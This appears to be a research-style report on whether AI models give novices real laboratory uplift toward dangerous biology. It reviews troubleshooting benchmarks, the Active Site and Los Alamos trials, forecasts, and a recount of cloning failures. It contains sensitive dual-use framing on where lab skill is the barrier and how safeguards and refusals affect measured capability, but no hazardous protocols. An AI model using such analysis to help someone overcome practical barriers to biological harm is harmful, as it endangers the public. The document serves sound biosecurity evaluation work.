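| ProtocolQA, free-text version | Short written answer | 54% | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% |
| Private quiz with Gryphon Scientific | Choose one of four | 80% | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% |

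Whether the model passes the threshold on the private quiz depends on how refusals are counted. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. On the other three tests, the result is the same either way.

The thresholds are less precise than their decimal places make them look. For the first three tests, OpenAI uses the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. Nineteen scientists took the free-text ProtocolQA, but only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so the TroubleshootingBench threshold depends on the two or three best of them.

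A threshold set at the level of strong experts also makes it easy for a model to look safe. AI Frontiers objected in 2025 that company thresholds were becoming so high that a real virologist, skilled enough to cause serious harm, might fall below them. The average virologist scores 22.1% on the VCT, well short of OpenAI's 31%. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's 41% on ProtocolQA is below a strong scientist's score but could match a typical scientist's, and a model at that level would help a novice a great deal.

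If models mostly remembered protocols from their training data, they should do better against experts on published protocols than on unpublished ones. GPT-6 Astra did the reverse, passing the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols, and missing it on ProtocolQA, which uses published ones. The two tests were given to small, different groups of experts, so this may be an accident of who took which test. It still counts against the idea that the model scored high on TroubleshootingBench by remembering published text.

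OpenAI wrote that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, that the private quiz may already be saturated, and that it might retire both. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still lists both. A test can't provide rule-out evidence once models are past the level that was supposed to cause concern, even though a score of 48% leaves a lot of room for improvement. Models still score below the threshold on only one of OpenAI's four tests, ProtocolQA, which uses the crudest errors in the best-known protocols.

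### What the form of the answer changes

If the task about the student's cells came with four options, including "the enzyme stayed on too long", the solver would only have to recognise that this cause fits, rather than think of it. Multiple choice therefore removes what may be the hardest part of diagnosis, especially when nobody in the lab has seen the failure before.

ProtocolQA gives a rough idea of how much the question format matters. Experts averaged 79% on the original test. When OpenAI turned 108 of its multiple-choice questions into free-text ones, even an expert at the 80th percentile scored only 54%. Different people took the two versions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

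The VCT's select-all format, besides making guessing almost useless, stretches the differences between solvers, because a single mistake loses all the credit for a question. Suppose every question had seven statements, and a solver judged each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right would be

*p*⁷

A solver who judged 81% of the statements correctly would then score about 22%, like the average expert, and one who judged 93% correctly would score about 61%, like GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only a rough estimate, because the statements in a real question are related to one another. But it suggests that the experts know far more than a score of 22% implies, and that a model can nearly triple their score by cutting the error rate per statement from 19% to 7%.

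All the possible answers are still on the page, however, so a solver can check the statements one by one against what they know without working out an overall explanation of what went wrong.

Free-text answers come closest to what a person in a lab would ask of a model, but they are harder to mark. A real failure may have several sensible explanations, and the writer of the question may have thought of only one. Singhal describes the work of writing marking schemes, or rubrics, that separate sound reasoning from a scientist's personal habits. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on reliable marking.

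A model can also score well on a carelessly written rubric by listing everything that might be wrong. Such a list helps much less in practice. If the student's cells take two days to die, checking ten possible causes one at a time could take nearly three weeks. Laurent and colleagues therefore instruct the model to name a single important error. The rubric for World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of specialist knowledge, instead lists points that an answer must contain and points that it must not.

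### Could an attacker just look up the right protocol?

When a question changes one step of a published protocol, anyone who has the original can find the error by comparing the two versions, without understanding biology. An attacker would normally start from the original, and so would not have to find the error. This is a serious weakness of ProtocolQA and a smaller one of ProtocolQA2, which includes some unpublished protocols.

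It matters much less for the VCT. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues answered very few of its questions correctly with the internet alone, so looking things up does not seem to get a beginner far. Virologists could also search the web, and most of them still got most of the questions wrong.

An experiment can fail even when the scientist has the right protocol. Singhal describes how scientists start with a published protocol and get it to work by trial and error, adjusting it for their instruments, substituting materials they already have, and tuning times and concentrations. The published protocol can't show which of these changes caused a failure, because it describes work done without them.

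### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Someone who plants an error in a written test knows exactly what is wrong. The procedure has one fault, which is bad enough to ruin the result, and the solver knows it is there. Real experiments, however, often partly work. Two small faults may combine, or the procedure may be fine and the measurement wrong.

Singhal saw models on real cases take a measurement at face value without asking whether the instrument was calibrated, treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and miss small differences in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. A test that changes a number in a protocol would catch few of these mistakes, so it may make a model look better at diagnosis than it is.

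How much better is unclear. GPT-5.6 scored about 54% on the VCT and 47.1% on BenchBench-Protocol, but the two tests differ in subject, format and marking, so the gap doesn't show the effect of planted errors. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to test the same models on invented and real failures of the same procedures and mark the answers with the same rubric.

BenchBench-Protocol draws its real cases from changes that eventually got a protocol to work, so it probably leaves out failures that nobody managed to solve. This bias may not matter much for a novice attacker, since experienced scientists can often solve the failures that stop a beginner.

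### Who makes the observations?

A written task has to tell the solver what happened, and someone with experience has already chosen the details. In the cell example, the decisive clue is that the unmoved dishes are healthy, but a novice might never think to look at them. Without knowing that, or that the liquid is clear, the student's best guess is bacteria, at 40%, and they might spend a week disinfecting a clean incubator.

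This objection is the hardest of the three to answer because it applies to every test in this section, however realistic the failure. An image in a VCT question helps only partly. The solver has to interpret it, but someone else has already recognized what was worth photographing.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, presents BioBasicsBench, a test that reduces this help. Its 100 routine tasks use raw experimental data, which OpenAI chose because images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. A model has to find the informative part of the data itself, but someone still had to run the experiment and record the data.

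Written tasks can also underestimate how much a model would help. In a conversation, a model told only that the cells keep dying can ask whether the liquid is cloudy and whether the other dishes are healthy, and it can tell the novice what to photograph. Fixed test questions give no credit for asking follow-up questions, even though a good follow-up may be what the novice needs.

### The part of tacit knowledge that words can carry

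Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, but diagnosing a failed experiment relies heavily on the kind that Jia and colleagues called weak tacit knowledge, and question writers have put some of it into words. In the private quiz that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, an outsider could answer the tacit knowledge questions only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

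GPT-6 Astra answered 86% of the questions in that quiz correctly when it didn't refuse. Knowledge that once required knowing someone in the right laboratory is therefore available from a model, at least when its safeguards don't block it. OpenAI considers learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. Because the model passed three of the four thresholds, the company treats it as able to give novices meaningful help, but notes that further wet-lab trials could change that conclusion.

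A correct diagnosis helps more with some faults than with others. If an enzyme stayed on a student's cells too long, the student can solve the problem by setting a timer. If the student is damaging the cells by squirting liquid at them too hard, one sentence from an AI model is enough to diagnose the fault, but the student still has to learn how hard to press.

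## What have trials in real laboratories found about practical skill?

Testing a model alone shows only what advice it gives. To find out whether that advice makes people more skilful, researchers have to test people using it in a laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call a gain in laboratory skill "real uplift", to distinguish it from help with knowledge or written plans.

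A control group is especially important in these trials because people also get better at lab work with practice. If someone ruins every dish in the first week and none in the eighth, the improvement may have come from the model, practice or a helpful video.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind (Hong et al.) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet.

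The choice of participants determines which attackers a result applies to. Participants in the Active Site trial were novices at lab work, but they were not representative of the general public. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological sciences and about a third in other scientific or technical subjects. Those who took a reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population.

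The tasks must be safe but still resemble what an attacker would do. Hong and colleagues used a harmless proxy for each kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. For example, their virus does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. They also used unrelated materials in different tasks, so nobody could combine the products into something hazardous.

The difficulty of the tasks is harder to get right. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that very few people in the control group should be able to finish, because a task that most people can do with the internet leaves little room for a model to help. But if hardly anyone finishes with a model either, the researchers have almost nothing to compare. Active Site tested its tasks beforehand and still misjudged their difficulty. It had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at one of the main tasks,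 but only 18% did.

The 39 sessions gave each participant up to 156 hours in the lab. Participants could use the study's computers only during sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. These limits kept the amount of practice similar across the two groups.

All participants received four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned to groups. Those in the model group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including OpenAI's o3, the Gemini 2.5 series and the Claude 4 series, as well as new models as the companies released them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

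Researchers also need to define success before they see any results, and the people judging the results should not know which group each one came from. Two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed them before the assessors measured them. The researchers realised that they had supplied too little material for the virus task, so they cut the amount of virus required to a fifth. They did this after the trial had ended but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

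### What the Active Site trial found

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers chose it because someone who fails at any of the three cannot build a virus from start to finish. Staff gave no laboratory instruction except on safety.

| Task | What counted as success | With models | Internet only | P value |
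|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | Diluting a dye accurately 15 times | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | Keeping human cells alive through three moves to fresh dishes | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Assembling two rings of DNA without errors | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | Making enough of a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | Finding the amount of a harmless genetic molecule to within a factor of two | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
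| All three core tasks | Success at each | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without. If the models made no difference, each of those nine people was about equally likely to be in either group. The chance of at least four being in the group with models would then be about the same as the chance of getting at least four heads in nine coin tosses, which is about three in four. Similarly, the P value of 0.759 means that luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%.

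The difference in cell culture was close to statistically significant. Of the people with models, 53 succeeded, compared with 42 of those without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. This result is suggestive, but cell culture was one of four separate tasks that the researchers compared as secondary outcomes. If models had no effect on any of the four, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still show a result this strong about one time in five.

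The group with models also did better on other measures of cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among those who succeeded, people with models typically needed three attempts, while the internet group needed four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can distort a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12. Together, the results make it likely that models helped novices grow cells.

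Models also seem to have helped people get further on tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps in total, from starting each task to final success. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of these steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the results aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the later steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to AI models moved people further along.

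The early lead also matters less for determined attackers. Participants chose which tasks to work on, and more people in the model group started each one, but a determined attacker would start anyway. A tool that makes starting easier is more likely to affect someone who might give up before ordering the first material.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). At the bottom of that range, AI access reduces the chance of success by about a quarter, and at the top it more than doubles it. The probability that access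 helps at all is 85.5%.

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than their preregistered outcome. But it uses far more of the data than comparing four finishers in one group with five in the other.

The trial gives no sign that gains on individual tasks compound across a sequence. If a gain of 1.42 times applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9). The same statistical model estimates a rise of only 1.32 times for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

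One reason is that success at the tasks was not independent. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, so if success were independent, the completion rate would be the cloning rate multiplied by the virus production rate. That gives 2.8% for the group with models and 2.2% for the group without. The actual completion rates were roughly twice as high with models and three times as high without, because people who managed one hard task often managed the other. A model that helps an already capable person with a second task therefore adds less to the number who finish than multiplying the rates would suggest.

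### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Because so few participants finished, chance strongly affects the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result of the main comparison. A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

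The calculation for this trial is short. Suppose the true success rate is 6.6% without models and about 20% with them. In groups of 76 people, the gap between the two observed rates then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. To pass a test at the 5% level that looks only for a benefit from models, the observed gap must exceed 1.645 standard deviations. For the observed gap to clear that bar in 80% of trials, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger:

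(1.645 + 0.84) × 5.5 ≈ 13.7 percentage points

Adding this to 6.6% gives a success rate of about 20%, three times the internet group's. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is a little stricter when few people succeed, so the rate would have to be nearer 22%. The table gives the power of the simpler test for effects of different sizes.

| True success rate with models | Rise over 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
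|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 19% |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 39% |
| 20% | 3 times | 79% |
| 30% | 4.5 times | 99% |

Even if AI models had doubled the number of novices who could complete the core sequence, this trial would more likely than not have found no significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had.

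The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap, but the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than they had expected.

Power describes the effects a trial is likely to detect, as estimated before it begins. The results can rule out more than the power calculation suggests. If the true success rate with models had been 20%, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer finishers in only about one in 4,000 trials. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not bring novices like these anywhere near a 20% success rate.

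The ratio between the groups' success rates is less certain, because the internet group's true rate is uncertain too. Five of its 76 participants finished, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large reduction, no effect or a bit more than a doubling. The result is evidence against a dramatic rise in novices' ability to do this work in eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller rise. Even a doubling could matter if many people tried.

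### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran an earlier and much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

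Three people with the AI model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A laboratory instrument then confirmed that the bacteria had made the protein in three of the four cases with the model and two of the three without.

All these differences favour the model, but none is large enough to mean much. Even the gap of three to one on the first attempt would arise by luck about a quarter of the time. With five people in each group, a difference would be statistically significant only if at least four more people finished in one group than in the other. The trial could therefore have detected only a very large effect.

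Staff also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers see participants attempt more of the procedure, but it raised the success rate in both groups and may have narrowed the gap between them. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most of the internet group eventually finished it.

A trial of this size is more useful for discovering what can go wrong. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, volunteers repeatedly received instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. They also found the video and speech distracting and mostly used text instead. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. A written test would be unlikely to reveal either problem, because both arose when a particular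 person tried to follow the model's instructions on a particular machine.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this that people and settings vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should concentrate on recording how people use the model and where they make mistakes. That is good advice for studying how uplift happens, but a company that wants to show that its model gives attackers little help needs an upper limit on the effect, which notes on ten people cannot provide. The Active Site trial could put a rough limit on uplift because it had 153 participants and counted their successes by a method fixed in advance.

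Both trials can divide the work into parts that a participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, when a participant fails on the first day, the researchers learn nothing about how that person would have done on the second and third. Active Site partly did this. Its participants could attempt cloning without having grown any cells, and those who kept failing the pipetting test could move on after ten days.

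### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what the forecasters said before and after seeing the results.

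| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do and how much models would help them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn, although 17 virologists are too few to establish that.

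The virologists seem to have judged uplift better. Their forecasts rose from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third, which is close to the ratio of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core sequence. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but it suggests that the virologists mainly misjudged the novices' ability, while the superforecasters mainly misjudged how much the models would help.

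The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The trial probably accounts for only part of this fall, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then. A modest response to the trial is still reasonable, because a deliberate attack requires more than laboratory skill and accidents in professional laboratories do not depend on novices.

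The forecasters' answers about a hypothetical trial fit this reading. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, against 5% of those without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, which means they thought a fivefold rise in novices' success would roughly double the overall risk. They did not think such a result likely, and expected about 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

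The same forecasters had just overestimated the effect of models, and they may have overcorrected. Their forecast for 2030 is lower than their original median forecast for 2025, even though models have improved a lot since the trial.

The result for the internet group may prove as valuable as the comparison. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, wrote in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. That result gives them a baseline, which will make it easier to interpret, for example, a gain of 15 percentage points in a later trial.

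### Would a real attacker gain more or less?

A laboratory trial can give wrong estimates of how often people succeed and of how much a model adds to their success (the uplift). A feature of the trial that makes the work easier for everyone inflates the success rates, but it may leave the measured uplift unchanged or even make it too low.

Active Site gave participants a fully equipped lab and a stock of materials. An attacker would have to acquire these, set them up and avoid attention, so the trial overstates how often novices working by themselves would succeed. But both groups had the same lab, and if models are good at helping people choose and set up equipment, supplying everything removed work in which the model group might have gained an advantage.

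The tasks were also simpler than an attack. Participants did each task separately and never had to combine them, and the virus they made is easier to produce than, for example, influenza. Fewer people in either group would succeed at harder work, but uplift could rise or fall. Common techniques have many good videos and guides online, so a model may help more with techniques that lack them. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But models' advice may get worse as the work becomes more specialised. In this trial, models gave clear instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong ones for cloning.

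The models in the trial had no safety classifiers, so they were more useful for openly dangerous work than the public versions would have been. This may have made little difference for the trial's harmless tasks, but it matters when someone applies the result to an attacker who has to use a model with its safeguards on.

The trial may understate uplift, mainly because many participants did not get the best out of the models. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish may be the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. Righetti adds in an essay for METR that trials like this measure the model's ability and the user's ability together, and that users may take a long time to learn. Other developers may spend months building tools that make a model more useful than it was on release.

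The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But participants were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. A better test would give a random subset of participants much more training with the models before they entered the lab.

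Eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work, and more people in both groups would probably finish in a longer trial. Whether a longer trial would show more uplift depends on how the models help. If they mainly save time, the internet group might catch up. Half of the people with models had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of those without by day 45, so a trial that stopped after five weeks would have made the models look more helpful than the full eight weeks did. If the models instead help people past obstacles that they would never get past without them, the gap would grow as more people with models reached the later steps.

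An attacker's motivation is difficult to reproduce in any ethical trial. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as unsuccessful. A committed attacker might persist for longer and work in the evenings, which the trial did not allow. They would probably be more likely to succeed with or without a model. But persistence may also give them more chances to benefit from a model, since they can ask it for help after each failed attempt.

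Participants also knew which group they were in, because people can tell whether they are using an AI model. Those without one might have tried harder to compensate, or lost interest. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

Given these biases, the trial almost certainly overstates how many novices could complete this work without a laboratory provided for them. The arguments that it understates uplift seem somewhat stronger than the arguments that it overstates uplift, especially for an attacker who has learned to use AI models well, but nobody has measured the size of the error.

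Neither trial covers trained biologists or teams. Righetti argued in the METR essay that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

Both trials also used models that are now well over a year old, and there seems to be no later laboratory trial of comparable size. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and concluded that a trial with newer models could show more uplift.

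## Were the novices held back by their hands or by bad advice?

Someone can fail to assemble a ring of DNA because they handled the right pieces clumsily, or because they chose the wrong pieces, even if their technique was perfect. The Active Site trial counts both as failures at cloning, so its success rate doesn't show which mistake was more common. The difference matters for judging newer models, because a better model can correct a wrong choice of pieces but can't make anyone less clumsy.

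Active Site attributed the low success rates to hard tasks, a short timeframe and participants' lack of laboratory experience. All three are plausible, but lack of experience could mean either clumsy pipetting or not knowing which materials to ask for.

### Recounting the cloning task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis that separates some of these causes. They reconstructed participants' timelines and read their laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

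Cloning began with a choice that needs no laboratory skill. Participants received the sequences of 17 ready-made pieces of DNA and of the two rings they had to build. They could compare the sequences on a computer to work out which pieces formed each ring and which method would join them. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step because every later step depended on it, because a model with enough context should get it right, and because the outcome was easy to check in the notebooks.

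Hong and colleagues recorded whether each participant requested the correct materials. Of the 60 people with models who requested any, 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those made both rings. The other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. However, many participants had requested several pieces at once, with the right ones among them, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in their last attempt at assembly.

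| Stage reached | People with models | Lost since the stage before | Possible reasons for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 | Leaving early, working on other tasks |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 | Wrong choice |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 | Wrong choice |
| Made both rings without errors | 12 | 17 | Poor technique, undiagnosed failures, lack of time |

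Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice that manual skill could not have fixed. Excluding those 31 raises the success rate for the hands-on step from 12 out of 56 (21%) under the original coding to as much as 12 out of 29 (41%).

Both ways of counting give the same overall result. In each line below, the three figures are the share of people who requested materials, the share of those who chose correctly, and the share of those who then succeeded at the bench:

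Original coding: 0.78 × 0.93 × 0.21 = 0.16

Recount: 0.78 × 0.48 × 0.41 = 0.16

Under the original coding, perfect choices could have raised success by a factor of at most 60/56, or 1.07, and perfect bench work by at most 56/12, or 4.7. After the recount, the limits are 2.1 for choices and 2.4 for bench work. Bench work is still the larger barrier, but only slightly, and a model that always led people to the right choice might double the number who succeed, which the original coding had all but ruled out.

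### Would the right pieces have been enough?

Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those people probably would have failed more often than the 29 who chose correctly. People who managed one hard task in this trial often managed another, which suggests that the 29 were more able or more careful on average.

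If the other 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 people would have completed the cloning task. If they had succeeded at half that rate, the total would have been about 18. The 41% is uncertain, since 12 out of 29 is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

Judging novices by their last attempt can also misclassify them. Someone who used the right pieces, ruined them through poor handling and then switched to wrong ones counts as having chosen wrongly. Someone who spent weeks on the wrong pieces and found the right ones just before the trial ended counts as a bench failure, although the wrong choice used up the time they needed. The first error overstates the role of bad choices and the second overstates the role of poor handling. A record of every attempt would show which error is larger.

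In the results that Hong and colleagues published, twenty-two people with models made at least one ring that was correct or nearly correct, with up to ten errors. Ten of them never finished both rings perfectly, but they had carried out every physical stage of the work successfully at least once, so a complete lack of manual skill did not stop them.

In the internet group, 18 people got as far as one nearly correct ring and 14 finished both. The group with models was therefore ahead at the first ring and behind at the end. With so few people, luck could easily explain the reversal, but we would also expect it if models helped people start and then misled some of them.

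All the counts in the recount table come from the group with models. To tell whether bad advice deprived that group of an advantage, we also need to know how often people without models chose wrongly. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but requests proved to be an unreliable measure. If the internet group was equally good at the bench, its 14 successes imply that about 34 of its 76 members chose correctly, against 29 of the 77 with models. The models would then not have helped people choose, and might have slightly hindered them. Recounting the internet group's notebooks in the same way could show whether it was in fact equally good at the bench.

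Even flawless advice on the choice of pieces might not have changed the trial's main result. Of the 12 people with models who succeeded at cloning, four also completed the other two core tasks. If 25 had succeeded at cloning and a third of them had completed the other two tasks, about eight of the 77 people with models, or 11%, would have finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. A trial of this size would miss a difference that small about three times in four.

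### From a wrong answer to a wrong choice

Participants can choose the wrong pieces without receiving wrong advice, if they misread a good answer or never ask. But the conversations suggest that the models were partly at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes, which fits the faulty cloning advice that Hong and colleagues had noticed. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

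Participants seem to have noticed the problem. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work.

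When an assembly yields nothing, the result does not show whether the pieces could not fit together or someone handled them badly. A novice who trusts the choice of pieces will blame their own technique and repeat the work more carefully, which may explain why so many people were still using the wrong pieces at the end of eight weeks. As Hong and colleagues point out, an expert could have checked the model's suggestion before using it.

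People outside laboratories also handle wrong advice badly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer difficult questions or decline. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with access to AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them more cautious, but still much less cautious than people without AI.

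Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong, so their experiments show how people treat bad advice, not how often they receive it. For cloning, the result suggests that using a model can be worse than having none. Someone without a model may know they haven't solved the puzzle and keep looking, but a confident wrong answer can lead them to start the lab work too soon.

Newer models would probably have misled fewer people. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The 2025 models were also much less reliable when prompts were poor. That weakness hurts novices most, because writing a good prompt takes some understanding of the problem. For example, a beginner might ask which pieces to use without saying what the finished ring should contain, and a model that guesses the contents will sometimes be wrong.

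Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably expect newer models to provide more uplift on this step, but that expectation doesn't apply equally to every task. The step is a part of cloning done entirely on a computer, where the researchers expected models to be especially useful, so better models have more room to help with it than with a purely manual step. Even with usable instructions for growing cells, 24 of the 77 people with models failed to grow them.

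### The case that skill defeats attackers

The idea that practical skill is a high barrier comes largely from studies of past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel argue from such studies that well-funded programmes failed for lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk is a strong example because its staff already had the full protocols, so an AI model that supplied them would have added nothing. Vogel sat on the advisory board that Active Site consulted about its trial.

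Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies the argument to AI. Biologists learn much like plumbers and surgeons do, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly while that person watches them. A protocol may include the instruction to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument. An incubator that drifts by half a degree can kill a culture, and someone who has worked with that incubator for a year will know how it behaves.

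Olvera adds that a person working alone in an improvised laboratory often would not know what they were missing, and might spend weeks without understanding why their cultures kept dying. This is a strong point, because a mentor can tell the learner which attempts were good, while a model may not be able to tell from a typed description.

The essay's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed no one. Its strain was not virulent, and its members also made mistakes in preparing and spraying the material. Olvera attributes the failure to a lack of experience with the particular steps.

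The example has the same ambiguity as a failed attempt at cloning. Starting with a harmless strain was a wrong choice, and someone with steady hands would have failed with it too. Other mistakes by the cult look more like missing judgment. Historical accounts usually record that a programme failed when it faced several barriers at once, and they rarely show what would have happened without one of them.

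A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay slightly exaggerates the difficulty. The reader thought that most of the materials are sturdier than Olvera suggests, and that most steps require only basic coordination and knowledge of a pipette. The reader also doubted that another group would repeat Aum Shinrikyo's incompetence. A single comment is weak evidence, but how much precision an attack requires is the right point to dispute.

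### The case that beginners learn quickly

Jia and colleagues, at SecureBio, argue that treating "tacit knowledge" as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is, because this groups pipetting with diagnosing undocumented failures. Their spectrum of skills runs from routine execution, where a person follows written instructions and makes fewer errors with practice, to expert judgment, which often requires a mentor. Their main point is that some expert judgment may be hard to acquire yet unnecessary for a dangerous outcome.

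Jia and colleagues support the claim about basic skills with the number of people who learn them. United States institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, including high-school students, take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues also estimate, in a passage that Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, that people need only days to learn techniques such as growing mammalian cells and can become competent within a few weeks. They add that imperfect technique can still give usable results.

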